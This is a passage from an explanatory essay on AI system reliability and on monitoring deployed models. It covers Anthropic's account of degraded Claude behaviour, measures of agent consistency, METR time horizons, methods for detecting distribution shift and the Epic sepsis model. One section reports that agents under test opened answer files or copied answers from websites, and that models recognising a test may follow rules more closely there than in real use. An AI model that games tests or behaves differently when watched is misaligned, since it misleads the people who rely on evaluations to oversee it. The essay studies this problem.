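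| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Less intelligent answers, but shorter waits |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

The 2025 faults didn't involve retraining the models, so choosing a version with a fixed name wouldn't have protected customers. The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's platform, which sells access to the same model, the share of requests affected peaked at 0.18%. Two companies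 that used the same model through different sellers could therefore have had very different experiences.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed these faults. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, the evaluations were noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms.

The routing fault was initially too rare for an ordinary test to detect. Even if every affected request had failed, a score of 80% would have fallen only to 79.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, testers would need about 62,000 independent tasks before the change and the same number after it. The average also does not show how unevenly the fault affected people. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

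The first change in 2026 was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic's tests had shown that the lower setting gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. The company changed the default back after users complained. The other two changes did harm that Anthropic hadn't expected. Code reviews and automated tests missed the fault that deleted earlier reasoning, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An unrelated change also hid the fault in most of the sessions staff tested. Several weeks of testing found no problem with the instruction to keep answers short. The 3% drop appeared only in a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation.

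Users noticed a problem before Anthropic could explain it. The company began investigating complaints in early March 2026. Nolan (2026) reported on them in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April, nine days before the company published its account. This time the API was unaffected, so applications that called the model directly avoided the problem.

These accounts are valuable because outsiders can't inspect the systems, but that also means outsiders can't check the accounts. They also cover only failures that drew enough complaints to prompt an investigation, so they don't show how often suppliers' changes make a model worse.

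### Steps that all have to succeed

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, and one bad step can ruin the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps in a row all succeed is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Raising the chance of success at each step to 99.9% would increase this to 90%. The calculation is a useful warning but a poor forecast, because real agents' errors aren't independent.

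Agents can repair their mistakes. A coding agent may run its program, see an error message and correct the code. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of them, it has about a 90% chance of finishing 100 steps with no mistakes left. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes agents' progress on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

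Errors also cluster. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on 90% of its tasks but gets a tenth of the steps wrong on the rest. Its overall error rate is still 1% of steps, but it completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks without a mistake. Anthropic's routing fault had a similar pattern. If 16% of requests had gone to the wrong server independently of one another, 97% of 20-request conversations would have included at least one misrouted request. If every conversation had instead stayed on its first server, only 16% of conversations would have been affected, but every request in them would have been misrouted.

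Dependence between steps can also make reliability worse than the simple calculation suggests. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at the third step may carry out the next 97 correctly and still produce something useless. When Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning, it kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, which made further mistakes more likely.

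### Occasional and dependable success

Two agents can have the same accuracy but differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at any task on each attempt, while another always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Over five attempts per task, the first solves nearly all the tasks at least once, but only 33% of them every time. The second solves 80% by either measure. A programmer who can check five attempts and keep the best one would prefer the first agent. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds would probably prefer the second, because the shop could learn which requests to give to staff.

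Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference from their five runs of each task. If an agent succeeds on a share p̂ of the runs, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of the five runs, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in this formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of 0.

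Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' own results page, lists average scores between 0.55 and 0.87 for the 15 agents. Two runs of the same task therefore ended differently between about 28% and 8% of the time, depending on the agent. The researchers found that agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

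Most agents coped well when a tool failed, such as when a service didn't respond, but some were sensitive to rewording of their instructions that didn't change the meaning. This is a problem for a shop whose customers might write either "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan".

#### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that it hasn't. Most of the small improvement in reliability came on simulated customer service, where the agents have a fixed set of tools and rules. Reliability hardly improved on GAIA, a set of more open-ended research tasks. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5* lists an accuracy of 62.8% and an overall consistency score of 0.61 on one of the two task sets, compared with 79.5% and 0.84 on the other.

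The conclusion depends partly on how the researchers define reliability. They designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeded in 80.0% of its attempts and had an outcome consistency of 0.85. The least accurate succeeded in 16.7%, with a similar consistency of 0.80. With five runs per task, these figures imply that the first agent solved at least about 60% of tasks every time, and the second at most about 11%. Measured by the number of tasks an agent can be trusted to complete, reliability has therefore improved greatly. It has lagged in the narrower sense that newer agents are still unpredictable on many of the tasks they can sometimes solve.

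Confidence scores could help with those tasks if they showed which attempts had failed. Despite the improvement in calibration, the agents' stated confidence often doesn't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. For the most accurate agent, its AUC was only 0.54, barely better than guessing. A shop that sent the least confident 20% of replies to staff would catch few of that agent's mistakes.

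The study covers a narrow range of tasks, and the researchers ran each set of tasks with only one agent program, although a different program might have made the same model more or less consistent. They also left out 24 of the 50 original customer-service tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. On the full set, agents that solved a task correctly could lose points because the answer key was wrong, which made them look overconfident.

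### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. Agents usually complete these tasks much faster than the experts do.

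Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. A user who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50% would therefore have to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

METR gets both numbers from one curve, which has the form

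$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.5, the two horizons imply that k is about 0.58. Extending the same curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about seven seconds, which mainly shows that the curve shouldn't be used that far from the data. In January 2026, METR (2026) warned that nobody can estimate 99% horizons without much larger and better benchmarks. These would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

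The 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement either. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so improvement on very long tasks can flatten it and lower a model's 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on short tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that, for recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 3 hours 8 minutes and its 80% horizon about 54 minutes, a ratio of 3.5 instead of nearly 11. The gap between occasional and dependable success is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the choice of curve.

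The 50% figures are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval for its successor, Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Dropping the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%.

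METR also warns against assuming that a model can be trusted with any task within its horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%, especially when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen than on software tasks.

In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, a length that has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon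 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

This difference matters for an application like the shop's, because it is much harder to mark a reply to an upset customer than to check whether a program runs. Suppliers can train models directly on tasks that a computer can mark, and benchmarks mostly consist of such tasks. METR therefore considers it hard to build automatically marked tests that don't overestimate performance in real work.

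### Models that recognise a test

Some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, which makes their test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. When Rabanser and colleagues checked their own GAIA tests, they found that some folder names revealed which benchmark the agent was working on. Agents could also open a file containing the correct answers, and in many cases they went straight to a website with a copy of them. The researchers fixed all three problems before publishing their final results.

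Copying answers is a form of leakage. Even when the answers are secret, test results can be misleading if the model recognises the test, because it might break its rules less often in a test than in use. The test cases then contain a clue that is missing from the deployment distribution Q, and the model's output depends on that clue. Adding more test cases with the same clue would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests. The shop can reduce the risk by testing with real emails, sent in exactly the same form as in daily use, but it can't be sure that it has removed every clue.

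## Detecting a loss of performance and finding its cause

Even a test on real emails in their everyday form shows only how a system performed on the day of the test. Someone has to keep measuring afterwards, which is hard mainly because true outcomes arrive late or never. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, and of a default only months after making the loan. Their main example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. The model scores each subscriber seven days before her subscription expires, and the service counts her as lost if she hasn't renewed within 30 days after it expires. Each outcome therefore arrives 37 days after the prediction. Some outcomes never arrive. For example, a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants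 it refuses would have repaid their loans.

Several methods try to make up for the missing labels. The fewer labels a method needs, the more it has to assume.

### Tracking errors on labelled cases

The most direct way to detect a loss of performance is to collect some labels and count the model's mistakes. If a hospital's X-ray model has an error rate of 6%, a radiologist who re-reads 200 randomly chosen images a week should find about 12 errors. If the hospital investigates whenever she finds 19 or more, chance alone will cause one or two false alarms a year. If the error rate rises to 10%, she will find 19 or more in about 64% of weeks, so the hospital will probably notice within two weeks. At five minutes an image, the re-reading takes her almost 17 hours a week.

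This method assumes nothing about the kind of shift, but it needs a representative sample of labelled cases, and the earliest labels often aren't representative. A loan that defaults after three months has a known outcome then, while a good loan may take three years to repay. Among loans made this spring, defaults will therefore be overrepresented in those with known outcomes. A lender has to compare loans of the same age, or recent batches will look worse than they are. Where staff act on predictions, the recorded outcomes also reflect what the staff did.

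### Comparing old and new inputs

Inputs arrive immediately, so many teams monitor those instead. A two-sample test calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the old and new inputs came from the same distribution. Standard tests work well for a single number such as income, but less well for a photograph, which consists of thousands of numbers. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of condensing each image before testing.

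The best method used the output of the team's existing classifier. For a task with ten classes, the classifier gives every image ten probabilities. The researchers ran one test per class, comparing the probabilities for old images with those for new ones. Running ten tests makes a false alarm more likely, so each test has to use a significance level of 0.5% to keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

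The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, after adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. Averaged over these changes, it detected 47% of shifts from 100 new images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones. The averages depend on which shifts the researchers chose to simulate, so a hospital can't use them to predict its own detection rate.

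Some of the detected shifts did no harm. In one experiment, a classifier learned to recognise 100 objects photographed from one side and then had to recognise them from the other. The test correctly detected a difference, but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer. The test even found a difference between the original training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that researchers had assumed was split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

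With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. If the share of self-employed borrowers in the earlier lending example rises from 10% to 10.5%, a comparison of 100,000 old applications with 100,000 new ones will almost certainly detect the change, although the error rate rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. The recession in that example, by contrast, left the application forms unchanged, so no test of the inputs would have detected it. Leest and colleagues report that engineers rely on such tests even though the results correlate only weakly with actual losses of performance.

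Rabanser and colleagues suggest using a few labels to find out whether a detected shift is harmful. They train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, pick the cases it is most confident are new, and have someone label those. If the deployed model does badly on them, the shift is probably harmful. But these are the most unusual of the new cases, so the model's error on them may be much higher than on new cases in general.

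### Disagreement between models

A more ambitious aim is to detect only harmful shifts, without new labels. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that many models can fit the same training data. When these models agree about a new case, the training data probably determine the answer, but when they disagree, the model in use may well be wrong.

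The D3M method trains a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each case. Before deployment, the developer draws many alternative sets of predictions for a batch of held-out cases, finds the set that differs most from the model's own predictions, and records how often the two differ. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal. Once the model is in use, the monitor does the same calculation for each new batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high. For example, if this maximum disagreement exceeds seven of 50 patients in only 10% of the held-out batches, a new batch of 50 with 12 disagreements raises an alarm. The monitor doesn't need the training data after deployment, which helps when those data are private.

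The researchers tested D3M on shifts already known to reduce accuracy, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. With 50 new cases, it detected the shift 69% of the time in heart-disease records from other hospitals, 74% in the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 99% in tumour slides from a new hospital. The test on classifier outputs detected it 46%, 12% and 87% of the time. An older disagreement method, Detectron, did better than D3M on the first two datasets, but it needs the training data and must retrain networks during monitoring. D3M's detection rate also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs on the heart-disease records.

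The researchers used hospital records to test for false alarms. They trained a model on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, and its performance hardly changed over the following years. D3M raised few alarms in that period compared with the other methods. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell. All the methods detected the drop, so D3M's advantage in these records was that it raised fewer alarms over harmless changes.

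Nguyen and colleagues assume in their theory that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so D3M has no guarantee of detecting a concept shift. Under that assumption, they prove that a real loss of performance always comes with increased disagreement between some pair of suitable models. Their proof of the reverse, that increased disagreement implies a real loss, requires disagreement to rise by more than twice the largest difference in the probability that the two input distributions give to any set of cases. Disagreement can't rise by more than that difference, so the condition can't be met, and the evidence that D3M's alarms indicate harm is experimental.

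Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if harmful shifts are rare. If one batch in 50 contains a harmful shift, and a monitor detects 74% of these shifts with a false-alarm rate of 10%, only about 13% of its alarms will be correct. A hospital that shut down its model at every alarm would usually be shutting down a working model. It would do better to label some cases after each alarm.

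### Recreating the shift on old data

Leest and colleagues estimate the size of a loss by reproducing the current conditions in old data whose outcomes are known. This requires knowing where the change came from. If the streaming service's records show less listening, people may be listening less, and more of them will then leave. But the program that matches users to their listening history can produce the same records if it fails and fills the gaps with zeros, which doesn't make anyone more likely to leave.

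A method that assumes the wrong cause of a change can estimate performance less accurately than simply assuming that nothing has changed. Leest and colleagues estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of departures it catches, on a scale from 0 to 1. When listening really fell, reweighting old cases to match the new inputs gave an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When the matching program failed, reweighting had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change.

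Their own method reproduces both changes. In a hypothetical case, 80% of the service's old customers were active listeners, with a prediction error of 5%, and 20% were inactive, with an error of 25%, so the overall error was 9%. The logs now show that matching fails for a random half of customers and that only 60% of the other half are still active. The team deletes the listening history of a random half of the old customers and runs the model again. The error for customers without a history is 20% if they are active and 30% if they are inactive, which raises the overall error to 15.5%. Reweighting the old customers to the new mix of 60% active and 40% inactive gives the team an estimate of 18.5% for the current error, without waiting 37 days for labels.

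The same records show how much fixing the matching program would reduce the error. With the new mix of customers, the repair would reduce it by 5.5 percentage points, to 13%. A team that tested the repair on the old mix would expect a reduction of 6.5 points.

Leest and colleagues evaluated the method on twelve TableShift datasets and three sets of records collected over time, after adding faults to the data. The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

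| Method | TableShift | Departing subscribers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Reweight on all recorded inputs | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Recreate the fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Recreate the fault and reweight | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

For the F1 score on loan defaults, the combined method was slightly less accurate than assuming no change. In the main experiments, the researchers specified which faults were present, which a real team would first have to discover. When several faults occurred at once and the researchers left some unspecified, the estimates got worse but usually remained useful.

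A twelve-week simulation with the subscriber data shows how the method could help engineers choose repairs. In week 6, a large share of user profiles was missing, but restoring them would have improved performance only a little. Correcting a changed payment code would have improved it the most. In week 12, updating an old snapshot of listening activity would have lowered the F1 score. The method did not detect a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled within a week. That fall was present in the original data, and Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause. Such a fall would occur if customers with the same records began to behave differently, a change the method can't reproduce without new labels.

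### Dividing a loss among its causes

Once some new labels are available, a team can try to estimate how much of a loss in performance each change in the data caused. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data come from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have a larger share of people whose employment is hard to predict, or people with the same recorded characteristics may be more or less likely to be employed there than in West Virginia.

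One can compare error rates for the same kind of person only if that kind occurs in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both P and Q:

$$S(x) \propto \frac{P(x)\,Q(x)}{P(x)+Q(x)}$$

They then move from P to Q in three steps. First, they change the inputs from P to S, keeping the old relation between inputs and outcomes. Next, they switch to the new relation, keeping the inputs at S. Finally, they change the inputs from S to Q.

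An invented bank shows how this works. It trained its model on salaried and self-employed borrowers, and now also lends to farmers.

| Borrowers | Share in P | Share in S | Share in Q | Old error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 60% | 50% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Self-employed | 40% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Farmers | 0% | 0% | 30% | unknown | 40% |

The error on P is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11%. For the borrowers in S, it is 12.5% with the old error rates and 17.5% with the new ones. On Q it is 25%. Of the 14 points lost, 1.5 come from a larger share of difficult but familiar borrowers, 5 from a changed relation between applications and repayment, and 7.5 from borrowers who were rare or absent in training.

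Each part needs a different remedy. The bank could reduce the first by reweighting its old loans. For the second, it needs new labels or new columns that explain why similar applicants now behave differently. For the third, it needs data on farmers.

For images, the weights come from a classifier that distinguishes old cases from new ones, as in importance weighting. If the classifier gives an old case a 90% probability of being new, that case gets a weight of 0.9 instead of 9, so a few unusual cases can't dominate the estimate. The bank needs fewer labels than it would to train a new model, because it only has to measure errors.

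The division is partly a convention. Cai and colleagues also allow a version of S based on the smaller of the two shares, which would change the bank's figures to 2.6, 5 and 6.4 points. They warn that the split between the two input terms may not be meaningful, and report that their general conclusions depended little on the choice of S.

The method can also misclassify a software fault as a change in the world. When the streaming service's program replaces listening histories with zeros, many active customers look inactive but still renew. This changes the relation between recorded inputs and outcomes, so the method would attribute much of the loss to the second part. A team following the usual advice for that part would collect new labels instead of repairing the program, as it should.

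In *"Why did the Model Fail?"*, Haoran Zhang and colleagues (2023) divide a loss of performance more finely, among the causal mechanisms that produce the data. They use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. Their method switches the mechanisms one at a time from their old state to their new one, in every possible order, and averages how much each mechanism's switch adds to the error.

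We can apply the rule to the streaming service by treating the matching program as one of the mechanisms. The error was 9% before either change, 13% with only the new mix of customers, 15.5% with only the failed program and 18.5% with both. The new mix adds 4 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 3.5 points. The failed program adds 6.5 points if it comes first and 5.5 if it comes second, so its share is 6. The two shares add up to the whole loss of 9.5 points.

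An engineer deciding what to repair needs to know that fixing the program now would gain 5.5 points, not 6. Leest and colleagues note that the Shapley method also requires labelled data from both periods and a known causal graph, which specifies what influences what. If the graph leaves out an important cause, the method will assign that cause's share to something else.

### The Epic sepsis model

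None of these methods can show whether an organisation should have prevented a loss. The Epic sepsis model is a good case for comparing the three explanations of failure, because several research teams have studied it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic Systems is a large American supplier of electronic health records. It built a model that regularly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

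#### What the studies found

Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. A different threshold could have changed the number of alerts but not the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

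*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% around the arrival of Covid, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021). The count of alerts can't show how many were spurious, because hospitals had postponed routine operations, the remaining patients were sicker, and Covid itself can cause sepsis.

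Epic overhauled its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, according to Casey Ross's report for STAT, *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

#### Would a better theory have helped?

Overfitting probably does not explain the Epic model's loss of performance. Epic trained a penalised logistic regression model, which is simple and well understood, on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. With so much data and such a simple model, the generalisation gap should have been small. A large difference between the model's training score and its score on unseen patients from the same three systems would suggest overfitting, but the published studies report no such difference.

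#### Was it distribution shift?

Cai and colleagues cite the model as an example of poor performance outside the training distribution. If that is the main cause, retraining on local patients should have prevented much of the loss. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this explanation. It reports AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network, so the same model worked much better for some groups of patients than for others.

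But Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined and timed sepsis differently, which can change the score even when the patients are the same. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) calculated the AUC in two ways for the same model at the same hospital. It was 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after doctors had already recognised the illness, it fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. That drop of 15 points is about as large as the gap of 13 to 20 points between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

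To separate these causes, researchers would have to score Epic's original patients and Michigan's using the same definition and timing. Any remaining difference would be due to the change of hospital. Researchers outside Epic would need the company's development data.

Distribution shift better explains the surge in 2020, because the patients changed within weeks while the model stayed the same. No developer could have collected Covid cases in advance, so the hospital could only watch the alerts and react, as it did.

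#### Was it the organisations?

Epic chose what the model would predict and let it use doctors' orders as inputs. An alert based on such an order comes after the doctor has suspected the illness, as in the earlier antibiotics example of leakage. Epic would have exposed this problem during development if it had defined sepsis independently of doctors' actions and counted only predictions made before doctors suspected the illness. Kamran and colleagues' comparison is strong evidence for this part of the explanation because it changed only which predictions counted.

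The hospitals could have run the model on their own patients without showing staff the results. The Michigan study did essentially this with existing hospital records, so the test was feasible before launch, at least for a large teaching hospital with its own researchers. The test would have given hospitals a reason to reject the model or demand changes, though it wouldn't have improved the model itself. A small hospital may have had too few sepsis patients or too little expertise to run the test, and would then have had to rely on Epic or on another hospital's results.

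The organisational explanation therefore fits the poor results of 2018 and 2019 best, because a known and affordable check would have revealed them whether the cause was the patients or the choice of target. Better results from Epic's overhauled version wouldn't show which of those two causes mattered more, because Epic changed the definition, the inputs and the advice on local training at the same time.

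### Why organisations monitor too little

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects reasons why monitoring falls short. The report, NIST AI 800-4, comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. The team reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. They focused on generative AI, but many of the problems they describe also affect older kinds of model.

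Some of the barriers are technical. Participants had no reliable correct answers to check outputs against, and no agreed thresholds for when a fall in performance requires action. Other barriers concern incentives and culture. Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, competition rewards speed, and companies gain little from reporting incidents or sharing information that could expose them to lawsuits. One participant said that internal approval for field studies could take months. Others didn't know who was responsible for fixing the problems that monitoring found.

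Even the best detector won't protect patients if its alarm goes to a data scientist who can't switch the model off and nobody tells the doctor who can.

The report is a good list of problems but can't show how common they are or how much harm they do. Rao and colleagues invited participants to two of the three workshops for their knowledge of the subject. They didn't record any of the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. For the review, they started from papers their own experts had chosen, followed the references and added suggestions from participants, with a cut-off in June 2025. They suggest that researchers may be neglecting the interaction between people and AI systems, because it came up relatively more often in the workshops than in the papers. The choice of participants or papers could also explain that difference. The report also doesn't compare organisations with and without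 a given barrier, so it provides no evidence that removing a barrier would make systems more reliable.

### Legal duties to monitor medical devices

Laws can require monitoring where incentives are weak. Since May 2021, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has required manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life. They must update a safety report at least once a year for higher-risk devices and at least every two years for medium-risk ones. The EU's AI Act will add a monitoring duty for high-risk AI systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

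In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, normally within 30 days. Since February 2026, their quality systems have also had to follow an international standard that includes collecting feedback after sale. American rules impose no general duty to measure a model's accuracy in use, although the FDA can require follow-up studies of particular devices. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers of AI devices plan to monitor performance, but guidance isn't binding.

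These rules apply only to software that counts as a medical device, and the original Epic model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. Injury reports would also have been a poor way to discover its weakness, because when the model failed to flag a patient with sepsis, staff saw no alert and had little reason to connect a late diagnosis with the software.
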